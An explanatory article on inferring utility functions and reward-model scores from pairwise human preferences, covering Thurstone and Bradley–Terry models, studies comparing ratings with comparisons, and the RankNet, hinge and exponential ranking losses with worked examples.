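# Learning a utility function from pairwise human preferences with ranking losses

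## Utility, comparisons and scores

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe what people want, and engineers use them to specify what a machine should aim for. Hardly anyone could write down their own utility function, but most people can say which of two drinks, essays or chess moves is better. Each such judgement is a pairwise comparison.

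Some methods in statistics and machine learning use many pairwise comparisons to infer a score for each item. A scoring model takes one item and returns its score. The model is a function with adjustable parameters, often a neural network. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a ranking loss, a penalty that is large when the scores order a pair differently from the human judgement. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, build scoring models called reward models in this way and use the scores to train an AI system or to select among its outputs.

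### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Suppose somebody chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, gives two sets of utilities that fit these choices equally well: tea 3, coffee 2, milk 1, or tea 100, coffee 0, milk −8. If the utilities carry only information about order, they are ordinal and the two sets are interchangeable. Cardinal utility also fixes how large the differences are. The step from milk to coffee is as big as the step from coffee to tea in the first set, but less than a tenth as big in the second.

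This starts to matter when chance is involved. The same person might be offered either a coffee or a coin toss that gives tea on heads and milk on tails. On the first set of numbers, the toss is worth 2 on average, the same as the coffee. On the second, it is worth 46 and the coffee 0, so the person should toss the coin. The order of the three drinks is not enough to determine which option the person should choose. Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and others held that choices reveal only an order, and they wanted to give up the idea of utility as a magnitude.

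Cardinal utility does not need a natural zero or unit, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change how the person ranks gambles. The Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales differ in the same way. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the ratio of two temperatures depends on the scale, but the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 15 on either scale.

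### Measuring utility with lotteries

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered the sceptics with a procedure for measuring utility. (The philosopher Frank Ramsey had the main idea in 1926.) In the simplest version, a person ranks all possible outcomes, and the worst gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. These two values are arbitrary, like 0 and 100 on the Celsius scale. For every other outcome, an experimenter offers a choice between that outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst one otherwise, and varies p until the person finds the two equally good. The outcome then has the same utility as the lottery's expected utility, which is the average of the lottery's utilities weighted by their probabilities, or p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. For example, if milk is the worst drink and tea the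 best, and a person finds coffee for certain as good as a lottery with a 20% chance of tea and an 80% chance of milk, coffee has utility 0.2.

All this assumes that the person values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this holds exactly when the person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Without transitivity, a person could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function fits such a cycle, because A's utility would have to be greater than itself. Sankaran, Derechin and Christakis (2021), in *CurmElo*, a method for ranking things by forced choices, note that nobody can say which item in a cycle is top, since that depends on what it is compared with. The other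 axioms concern lotteries. One of them, independence, means that mixing the same third prize into both options, at the same odds, does not reverse a preference.

Even for a person who satisfies every axiom, utility is cardinal only with respect to lotteries, according to the encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*. The 0.2 for coffee describes how somebody chooses between gambles over drinks, not how much they enjoy coffee.

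Health economists use this procedure and call it the standard gamble. YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016), a glossary entry from a health economics consultancy, describes the usual question, which asks whether the respondent would rather live a certain number of years in a given state of health or take a gamble between the same number of years in full health and immediate death. The interviewer changes the risk of death until the respondent is indifferent. These questions are hard to answer, and the answers do not match the theory's predictions. Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities*, compared the standard gamble with another lottery method. People who obey the axioms would produce the same scale under both, but the standard gamble gave substantially higher utilities.

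The procedure also takes a lot of work. Its first step, ordering all outcomes, cannot be completed for a chatbot because nobody can list every reply it might give. Even for a list of 1,000 outcomes, estimating p to within one percentage point by repeated halving takes about seven questions per outcome, or some 7,000 choices between a certain outcome and a gamble.

One could drop the lotteries, settle for an ordinal scale and simply sort the items by asking for comparisons. An economical sorting method needs roughly 8,500 comparisons for 1,000 items, against 499,500 if somebody judges every pair. But it saves that effort by treating each answer as final. To place a new item in a sorted list of 1,000, one compares it with the middle item, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs to, and so on for about ten comparisons. Take an item that belongs 900th from the bottom. One wrong answer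 at the start sends it into the lower half, at least 400 places too low, and nine correct answers afterwards cannot bring it back. If people get one comparison in twenty wrong, about 40% of new items will meet at least one wrong answer on the way in. (People probably err most on close pairs, where a mistake does less damage, so the real harm may be smaller than this sounds.)

Repeating every question would help, but it would require several times as many answers. It would also raise the new problem of how to treat a pair when the answers split six to four.

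### Choices as noisy readings of hidden scores

If A beats B six times in ten and beats C every time, that suggests B is close to A in utility and C is further away. Errors in the comparisons can therefore provide information about distance that a perfectly reliable ordering would not.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced a method of measurement based on comparisons. The same observer, shown the same pair twice, often gives different answers. Thurstone concluded that the impression an item makes fluctuates around a most common value, which we can call the item's hidden score, s. In each comparison, the observer perceives A as s_A + e_A and B as s_B + e_B, where e_A and e_B are errors that vary between occasions, and picks the item with the higher total. A therefore wins whenever e_B − e_A is smaller than s_A − s_B.

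What remains is to say how the errors behave. Thurstone used the Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. In his simplest version, Case V, all items have errors with the same standard deviation σ, and the errors on two items are independent. The difference between two such errors is again Gaussian, with standard deviation σ√2, so

P(A over B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Run backwards, the formula turns a share of wins into a distance. If A wins 84% of the time, the two items lie about 1.4σ apart.

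Nobody can observe the errors to check that they follow a bell curve. For a single observer, Thurstone didn't need to assume that they do, because he defined the scale as whatever spacing of the items makes the impressions follow that curve. For a group of judges, he conceded that the curve was an assumption, though a safe one unless prejudices split the group.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a slightly different model in 1952. They gave each item a positive "worth", w, and let A win with probability w_A / (w_A + w_B). Their formula also follows from Thurstone's picture with a different kind of noise, as Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, explain. If each item's error follows a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. With a suitable unit of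 measurement, the share of a logistic distribution below x is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Put the score gap in place of x and the result is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

This is Bradley and Terry's formula, with each score equal to the logarithm of the item's worth.

The formula above is simpler when written in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.1. In the formula, the odds of A over B are exp(s_A − s_B), so the log-odds are s_A − s_B. The Bradley–Terry model thus assumes that the log-odds of choosing one item over another equal the difference of their scores.

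The Bradley–Terry model has more behind it than the neat formula that Gumbel noise produces, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects a number of independent justifications. One, from 1967, treats a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. If the sensation is their average, the noise is Gaussian, which gives Thurstone's model; if it is the strongest of them, the noise is typically Gumbel, which gives Bradley–Terry. Another, published by I. J. Good in 1955, needs no noise. Good required odds to multiply along a chain, so that if A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A beats C at 6 to 1. If each item also has a single strength, only the Bradley–Terry formula meets this requirement.

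The choice of model makes little difference in practice. Both give each item a 50% chance of being preferred when the scores are equal. The table compares them at three larger score gaps, with the Gaussian noise set to the same spread as the logistic noise.

| Score gap, s_A − s_B | Odds of A over B (Bradley–Terry) | P(A over B), Bradley–Terry | P(A over B), Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% | 70.9% |
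| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| 6 | 403 to 1 | 99.75% | 99.95% |

The two models differ mainly when the gap between items is large. At a gap of 6, the weaker item wins about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 2,100 under Thurstone. Telling those rates apart would take a lot of data. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, cites test data for typewriter carbon paper as one case where the two models gave very similar results.

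Fitting either model means finding the scores that make the whole collection of answers most probable. A mistaken answer then counts as an improbable event that the other answers can outweigh, so it no longer sends an item to the wrong end of a list. Bradley illustrates this with a taste test in which people made 372 comparisons among four versions of one product. The fitted worths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The last two imply that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time, although nobody compared that pair. The model also came close to the actual answers, implying 116 wins for version 2 over version 1 in 140 comparisons when the real figure was 112. A statistical test gave no reason to doubt the fit. Bradley reported that the model usually fitted well in his work on food and consumer products, which is encouraging but covers a fairly narrow range of preferences.

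### From taste tests to reward models

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry formula in the late 1920s, before Bradley and Terry did, as a way to rate chess players. Chess is still where most people meet something like it, in Arpad Elo's rating system. The winner of a game takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result is an upset. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, treats each Elo update as a small step towards the scores that best fit the Bradley–Terry model.

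Elo's system and the taste tests keep a separate number for each item, so an item nobody has compared with another has no meaningful score. A neural network can avoid this problem by computing the score from a description of the item. Gerald Tesauro did this for backgammon in his 1988 paper *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*. He had earlier trained networks on numerical scores for individual moves, but he thought such scores were foreign to how experts think about a position. So he recorded 400 games in which he played both sides, and trained new networks to distinguish the position he had chosen from the ones he had rejected.

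A network that takes in two positions could easily produce inconsistent comparisons, ranking a above b, b above c and c above a. Tesauro prevented this by building the network from two mirrored halves. Each half reduced one position to a single number, and the output depended only on those two numbers. Because numbers have a fixed order, the comparisons had to be transitive. In the largest and hardest class of positions, the new network chose the same move as Tesauro 65% of the time, up from 58% for the old one, with about 300 adjustable weights instead of 8,000. It did slightly worse than the old network in one of the four specialist classes. The complete system won 64% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, compared with 59% for the old system.

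In 2005 Chris Burges and colleagues published RankNet, which used the logistic formula to train a neural network to rank web search results. The same approach can be used to train an AI system by having people compare its outputs. Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, an early note on the idea, describes this as more promising than asking people to score outputs one at a time, especially at the start of training, when all the outputs would be bad. Reward models for language models are now usually trained on such comparisons, and most use the Bradley-Terry formula.

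## Why people compare more easily than they score

A reader who gives an essay 7 out of 10 needs some idea of what a 7 looks like. That idea usually comes from other essays the reader remembers, and it has to stay the same from the first essay in the pile to the last. Readers don't need a scale to pick the better of two essays, because they have both in front of them.

Scales differ a lot between people, even between experts. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to rate works from 1 to 5. The specialists could look at reference paintings for each level of the scale whenever they wanted. Even so, the average rating ranged from 2.30 for the strictest expert to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of ratings that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. (Three groups of experts rated different paintings, so some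 of this spread may come from the paintings.)

Comparisons are less affected by differences in how raters use a scale. Suppose a rater gives an item with hidden score s the number a + b × s, plus some noise, where a is the rater's generosity and b, which is positive, is how widely the rater spreads the numbers. If a strict rater judges half the items and a generous one judges the other half, the ratings partly reflect who judged what. When one person compares two items, a drops out because it adds the same amount to both, and b cannot change which is higher. Generosity may also drift over a long session, but this hardly matters for two items seen at the same moment.

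Using a scale takes effort, too. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who rated captions from 1 to 5 often had to reread them to work out where they belonged on the scale. But a comparison requires reading two captions instead of one, so one has to test which format is faster and more accurate.

### Seven experiments on Mechanical Turk

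Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people. Every question had a numerical answer. They randomly assigned each worker either to give the numbers or to see the questions in pairs and pick the one with the larger answer.

To compare the two formats, Shah and colleagues converted the numbers into comparisons. If a worker estimated one distance at 900 miles and the next at 700, they counted that as judging the first to be longer. A tie counted as half an error. Five of the tasks had true answers, but the tagline and search-result tasks did not, so for those two "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other.

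| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating ten taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Judging how much of a box a circle fills | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes in eight paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ten people's ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
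| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Estimating the pitch of ten piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of 20 image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had the lower error in all seven tasks, and workers who gave numbers took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long as those who compared. The most striking case was distances between cities. Workers who compared two distances directly ordered them correctly 83% of the time, while those who estimated each distance in miles did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

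Comparisons had a much smaller advantage on the tasks most like asking people what they prefer, leading by 2 percentage points on the taglines and 5 on the search results. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error here, since two people can like different taglines without either making a mistake.

### Why comparing can beat scoring

These results may seem to conflict with a theorem. Anyone who has a list of ratings can work out comparisons from it, and the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, rules out gaining information by processing data. More exactly, if Y is data about some quantity X, and someone computes Z from Y alone, then

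I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. It would seem to follow that comparisons can never be better than ratings.

But the inequality applies only to comparisons computed from the ratings. A person can know that San Francisco is further from New York than Chicago is without knowing either distance in miles. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two items by scoring each and checking which score is higher. If so, a direct comparison is a separate measurement with its own errors, which could be smaller than those in a comparison computed from ratings.

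The inequality does apply to the conversion in the experiments, because turning 900 and 700 miles into "longer" discards the 200-mile difference. The table is therefore somewhat unfair to ratings, since someone who had collected numbers would normally use them as numbers.

A comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit of information, while a rating from 0 to 100 could carry up to 6.7 bits. Errors reduce both amounts. If both orders are equally likely beforehand, a comparison that is wrong 17% of the time carries only about a third of a bit. Comparisons therefore need to be less noisy than ratings to make up for their lower maximum.

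### How low the noise must be

Shah and colleagues also studied this trade-off mathematically. Suppose there are d items with hidden scores, and enough money for n judgements. If all the money goes on ratings, each item gets n/d of them. Let each rating equal the hidden score plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_c. The average of an item's ratings then has an expected squared error of

σ_c² / (n/d) = d × σ_c² / n.

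If the money goes on comparisons instead, people compare every pair equally often. Shah and colleagues assumed Thurstone's model, with σ_o as the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison. There is no equally simple formula for the error in this case. They proved that, when n is large enough, the best possible method has a worst-case expected squared error per item between

0.0008 × κ × d × σ_o² / n and (5/κ²) × d × σ_o² / n.

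The worst case is the hardest set of hidden scores to estimate when no score is further than B from the average. The largest possible gap between two items is then 2B, and the term κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)) is the chance that the better item wins at that gap, multiplied by the chance that it loses. κ is never more than 1/4, and it is close to zero when the better item almost always wins at that gap.

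The factor d/n appears in the results for both formats. Doubling the number of judgements halves the error of the ratings and both bounds for the comparisons, so a larger budget favours neither format. The choice depends on the noise in a single judgement. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extended this result to a wider class of models that includes Bradley–Terry. The 2014 paper recommends trying both formats on a few items with known answers, measuring the noise in each, and then choosing. This advice is harder to follow when the judgements are preferences, because there are no known answers to check against.

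The theorem does not determine where the threshold lies. Even in the most favourable case, with κ at 1/4, the upper bound is 400,000 times the lower one. Comparisons are guaranteed to do better than ratings only if the standard deviation of their noise is less than about a ninth of that of the rating noise. They may well do better with far more noise than that, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

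Noise can also be too low, because we can estimate how far apart two items are only if the lower-scored one sometimes wins. This is why the upper bound grows when κ is close to zero. The 2015 paper proves that the worst-case error is unbounded if the hidden scores can be arbitrarily far apart.

Shah and colleagues then used the ratings as numbers to estimate the hidden scores, which they could do for three of their tasks. In each of 100 runs, they picked five workers at random from each format, estimated the scores, and rescaled both the estimates and the true answers to run from −1 to 1. For city distances, the mean squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with ratings. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with ratings. Ratings had a slightly lower error for spelling mistakes, at 0.350 against 0.358. The results for notes and spelling varied so much from run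 to run that only the advantage of comparisons on distances looks reliable. Comparisons gave a more accurate order in all three tasks. For distances, they put about 77% of pairs in the right order, against about 54% for ratings.

Comparisons must also connect all the items, which ratings don't need to do. A rating places an item on the scale by itself, whereas a comparison only links it to another item. If the comparison graph, whose points are items and whose links are the compared pairs, falls into two separate parts, the answers give no information about how the items in one part relate to those in the other. A single link between two large groups is not much better. Shah and colleagues' upper bound on the total error then grows with the cube of the number of items, compared with the square when people compare every pair.

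### Translations, captions and paintings

Not all later studies favour comparisons. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), university students judged machine translations from German into English. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, while 14 others saw the same translations in 400 pairs and chose the better of each pair or stated no preference. The researchers picked pairs that differed clearly in quality according to an automatic measure, which should have made comparing easier.

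Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement between raters was almost the same in both formats, at 0.2308 for ratings and 0.2385 for pairs. Normalising the ratings, by subtracting each student's average and dividing by the spread of that student's ratings, raised agreement to 0.2820. The improvement suggests that the students did use the scale differently, which is the usual argument for comparisons. It also shows that simple arithmetic can remove part of the problem, if each person rates enough items to estimate their average and spread.

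Students judged about a quarter of the items twice, so Kreutzer and colleagues could check how consistent each student was. Students were more consistent when comparing pairs than when giving ratings, with an average alpha of 0.51 against 0.40, but with so few students a gap of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.16). When the researchers kept only the more self-consistent students, agreement between raters rose to 0.51 for normalised ratings and 0.39 for pairs. There were only eight students in one group and five in the other, with a different cut-off for each. When the researchers instead dropped the most disputed translations, agreement was slightly higher for pairs, at 0.35 against 0.32.

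The students found comparing translations only a little easier than rating them. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), comparing averaged 5.7 and rating 4.8. Those who rated had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other, while those who compared had trouble when the translations were similar or equally bad.

Ratings were also more useful for training. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on the normalised ratings and another on the pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula for the second. The ratings model's estimates tracked translation quality better, with a rank correlation of 0.22 against 0.13, though both are low. The researchers then used each model to improve a translation system. The system's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings model and to 27.8 with the pairs model.

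In the caption study, Minni and colleagues found that people agreed more when comparing captions than when rating them. Eight people rated ten captions, compared ten pairs of captions for different images, and compared ten pairs for the same image. After the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, two raters agreed on 85% of pairs on average. They agreed on 95% when comparing captions across images and 90% when comparing captions for one image.

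The 95% figure is high largely because most of the chosen pairs had an obvious answer. In earlier ratings of the same captions, the two options differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale. The 90% figure is better evidence because the options there differed by only 1.16 points, less than the gap of about 1.4 points between captions in the rating task. Comparing was barely faster than rating, at about 9.5 seconds per question against 10.2.

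*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), a study of paintings that involved two of the same researchers, found nearly the opposite. People took 10.7 seconds for a comparison, about 60% less than the 27.3 seconds they took for a rating. But the correlation between raters was 30% lower for comparisons, which the abstract omits. For the beauty of representational paintings, two raters agreed on average on 85% of pairs when the comparisons were derived from their ratings, but on 44% when they compared the paintings directly. That category had five people and five direct comparisons, so these percentages can vary widely.

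Comparisons save proportionally less time over a whole project than they do per judgement, because each one carries less information than a rating. Bethi and colleagues estimate that collecting five ratings for each of 1,000 paintings would take 38 hours, while five comparisons per painting would take 15. But their experiments suggest that a model needs about ten comparisons per painting to perform about as well as one trained on the ratings. Those would take 30 hours, 21% less than the ratings.

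The study of Chinese paintings is larger and better controlled, since the same 15 experts used both formats on the same 150 works. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how similar the rankings were with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made over 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, which could explain some of the gap, but they also agreed more often on individual pairs when comparing. All five experts in a group agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared directly and on 29% of the same pairs when the comparisons came from their ratings. One weakness is that all the experts did the ratings first, so they already knew the paintings when they began to compare.

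This extra agreement took much more expert time, about 108 hours for the comparisons versus about 7 for the ratings. One expert's comparisons, about seven hours of work, had a correlation of 0.86 with their whole group's ranking. The ratings of three experts, about an hour and a half of work in total, reached 0.91. The experts compared half of all possible pairs, and a smaller share might have done nearly as well.

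On this evidence, comparing is often less noisy than scoring, but how much less depends on the task. The time it saves ranges from none to more than two thirds.

### When the format changes the answer

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that ratings and comparisons are not always noisy readings of the same hidden score. The discussion so far has assumed that they are. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair gave a high chance of a modest win, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other gave a lower chance of a bigger win, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

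People first chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

Random error cannot easily explain this. If people were merely careless, they would also often choose the riskier bet and put a higher price on the safer one, but that was much rarer. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, but give the odds more weight when they choose. If so, a utility function that fits their choices will not fit their prices, however many answers one collects, which makes prices difficult to use as training labels.

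Something similar may happen when people judge the output of language models. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected judgements on 500 pairs of responses from a small language model. Some workers rated each response from 1 to 7, and others saw the two responses together and chose the better one or called them equal. The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs.

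This number makes the formats seem more at odds than they were, because in most of the mismatches one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both had a winner. Some mismatches also come from disagreement between people, since different workers did the rating and the comparing. Even within the comparison format, a single worker agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. By the same scoring, the two formats agreed about 63% of the time. Each format's result combined the answers of three workers, so the formats should have agreed more than that if they measured the same thing. But it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch is due to the format.

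Bansal and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, as the judge in both formats, which removes differences between people. The two formats gave different results for 58% of about 42,000 pairs, again mostly because of ties, and opposite winners for 9%. In another test, annotators saw the two responses in a pair side by side and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings ordered the responses differently from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing two responses together may therefore change the judgement even when the scale stays the same.

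It is less clear how people judge responses differently when they rate and when they compare. Bansal and colleagues report that people give higher ratings to dense responses but favour accuracy when they compare. But in one of their examples, the workers who compared the responses preferred the denser one, while those who rated them marked it down.

The format also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of several hundred new instructions, the small language model wrote 64 responses, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Human judges then evaluated the chosen responses against a stronger model's. When the judges compared responses directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the small model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained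 on ratings raised it by 5.3. When the judges rated each response separately, the gains were 4.3 points with the comparison-trained reward model and 5.0 with the ratings-trained one.

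## How RankNet learns scores from pairs

Microsoft developed RankNet to order web search results. In 2004, its software for training a search ranker, The Flying Dutchman, took several days on a cluster of computers. RankNet took a couple of hours on one machine and gave more relevant results, according to Microsoft's *RankNet*, a retrospective by Chris Burges. The method is not specific to search. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) presents it as a way to train any scoring model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, and tests it on neural networks.

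### From two scores to a loss

The network takes a list of numbers describing an item and outputs a single number, the item's score. For a web page and a search query, one number in the list might indicate whether a word from the query appears in the page's title.

To train on a pair, the computer runs the network once on A and once on B, with the same parameters both times, and gets the scores s_A and s_B. It then subtracts one from the other:

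o = s_A − s_B.

The logistic function turns this difference into the probability that A is the better item:

P = e^o / (1 + e^o).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, since dividing top and bottom by e^o gives 1/(1 + e^−o).

The human judgement supplies a target probability, P̄. It is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. Cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits a target, compares the two:

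C = −P̄ × log P − (1 − P̄) × log(1 − P).

If the person chose A, the second term is zero and the loss is −log P, where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.105 if the model gave A a 90% chance, 0.693 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%. Minimizing the total loss over all the pairs maximizes the probability the model assigns to the whole set of answers. Statisticians fitted the taste tests in the same way, but RankNet gets its scores from a neural network.

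The formula gets shorter if we write it in terms of o. From the definition of P, log P = o − log(1 + e^o) and log(1 − P) = −log(1 + e^o). Putting these into the cross-entropy gives

C = −P̄ × o + log(1 + e^o).

### How one comparison moves the scores

Training reduces the loss by gradient descent. The computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, and then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the score difference, the rate of change is

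dC/do = −P̄ + e^o / (1 + e^o) = P − P̄.

So the gradient is just the predicted probability minus the target. Because o rises with s_A and falls with s_B, the gradients for the two scores are equal and opposite:

∂C/∂s_A = P − P̄ and ∂C/∂s_B = −(P − P̄).

When the person chose A, the step raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, in proportion to 1 − P, the probability the model gave to the person choosing B. This probability is close to 0 when A's score is far above B's, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and close to 1 when B's score is far above A's.

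Suppose A has a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5, and a person prefers A. A's score minus B's is −0.3, so the model gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.3) = 0.426 that A is preferred. The loss is −log 0.426 = 0.854. Its gradient is 0.426 − 1 = −0.574 for A's score and +0.574 for B's. If we apply one gradient descent step directly to the scores with a learning rate of 0.5, A's score rises by 0.5 × 0.574 = 0.287 and B's falls by the same amount.

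| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.2 | 0.487 |
| Score of B | 0.5 | 0.213 |
| Probability of A over B | 0.426 | 0.568 |
| Loss | 0.854 | 0.565 |

In this case one step was enough to reverse the order. Real training uses much smaller steps, and it cannot move the scores directly, because they come out of the network. It changes the network's parameters, called weights. For a weight w, the gradient is

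∂C/∂w = (P − P̄) × (∂s_A/∂w − ∂s_B/∂w).

The simplest scoring model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For each weight, the bracketed term is then the difference between A's and B's values for that feature. If A has the query in its title and B does not, and the two pages are equally long, the weight on titles goes up and the weight on length stays the same. This raises the score of every other page with the query in its title, including pages that nobody has compared.

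An item usually appears in several pairs, and its pushes add up. Suppose A, B and C all have the same score, and people prefer A to B, A to C and B to C. Each comparison pushes with a strength of 0.5. A gets two pushes up, C gets two pushes down, and B gets one of each, so its score doesn't change. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010), a later overview, describes these totals as forces acting on the items in a list. Adding up the pushes before updating the weights also saves a lot of computing. The update is the slow step, and the original program did it after every pair, so the work grew almost with the square of the number of pages per query. With the pushes added up first, it grows roughly in proportion to that number.

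### Single scores, split votes and ties

A network could instead take both items at once and return a probability directly. Burges and colleagues rejected this because it would be too slow for many uses. Judging every pair among 1,000 search results would take 499,500 runs of such a network, while RankNet needs 1,000 runs and a sort. RankNet's orderings are also always transitive, like those of Tesauro's backgammon network. *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited* (Köppel, Segner and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a wider family of networks that includes RankNet.

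The target does not have to be 0 or 1. If seven people out of ten prefer A, P̄ can be 0.7, and the loss is then smallest when the model also gives A a 70% chance, which means a score difference of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. One gets the same result by feeding in the ten answers separately, because seven losses with a target of 1 and three with a target of 0 average out to the loss for 0.7. (Targets for different pairs still have to fit together if one set of scores is to reproduce them all.)

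When everyone prefers A to B, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap between their scores grows, and it never reaches a minimum. The scores keep moving apart until something else stops them, such as other comparisons, the limits of the network or the end of training.

For a tie, the target is 0.5. The loss is then smallest when the two scores are equal and grows symmetrically with the gap in either direction. It is less clear whether to train on ties at all. Köppel and colleagues argue against it because the order of two equally good items in a sorted list does not matter, and leaving ties out gives the network more freedom to get the other pairs right. That is reasonable if one only needs the order, but a tie is also evidence that two items are close, which is useful to someone who cares about the size of the gaps.

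Finally, the loss grows only linearly when the order is badly wrong. If the person chose A but the model scores B 10 points higher, the loss is almost exactly 10, and each additional point of difference adds about 1 to it. A squared penalty would grow much faster. Burges and colleagues expected the linear growth to make training more robust when some of the labels are wrong.

### Hinge and exponential losses

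Before RankNet, Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer used a ranking loss to learn scores from pairs in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (1999), where they called the scoring function a utility function. Their method adapts the support vector machine, which separates two classes of data by as wide a margin as it can. The preferred item should score at least 1 point more than the other, and the loss is the size of any shortfall. If t is the preferred item's score minus the other item's score, the loss is max(0, 1 − t), known as the hinge loss.

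Three years later, Joachims used the same loss in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, with comparisons inferred from users' clicks. In one example, a user clicked on the first, third and seventh results of a search. Someone reading from the top must have seen the second result before clicking on the third, so the third is probably more relevant than the second. By the same reasoning, the seventh is probably more relevant than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. The clicks show only that the user thought some pages looked better than others nearby, not that any of them is good.

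RankBoost uses an exponential loss, e^−t. *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 2003) presents it as a way to combine many crude rankings into a good one. If the goal is to recommend films to one viewer, for instance, a crude ranking might put all the films that another viewer rated above some level ahead of the rest. RankBoost adds one crude ranking at a time. After each, it increases the weight of the pairs that this ranking put in the wrong order and reduces the weight of those it got right, so the next ranking is chosen mainly for how well it orders the hardest pairs. These changes multiply, so each pair's weight ends up proportional to e^−t.

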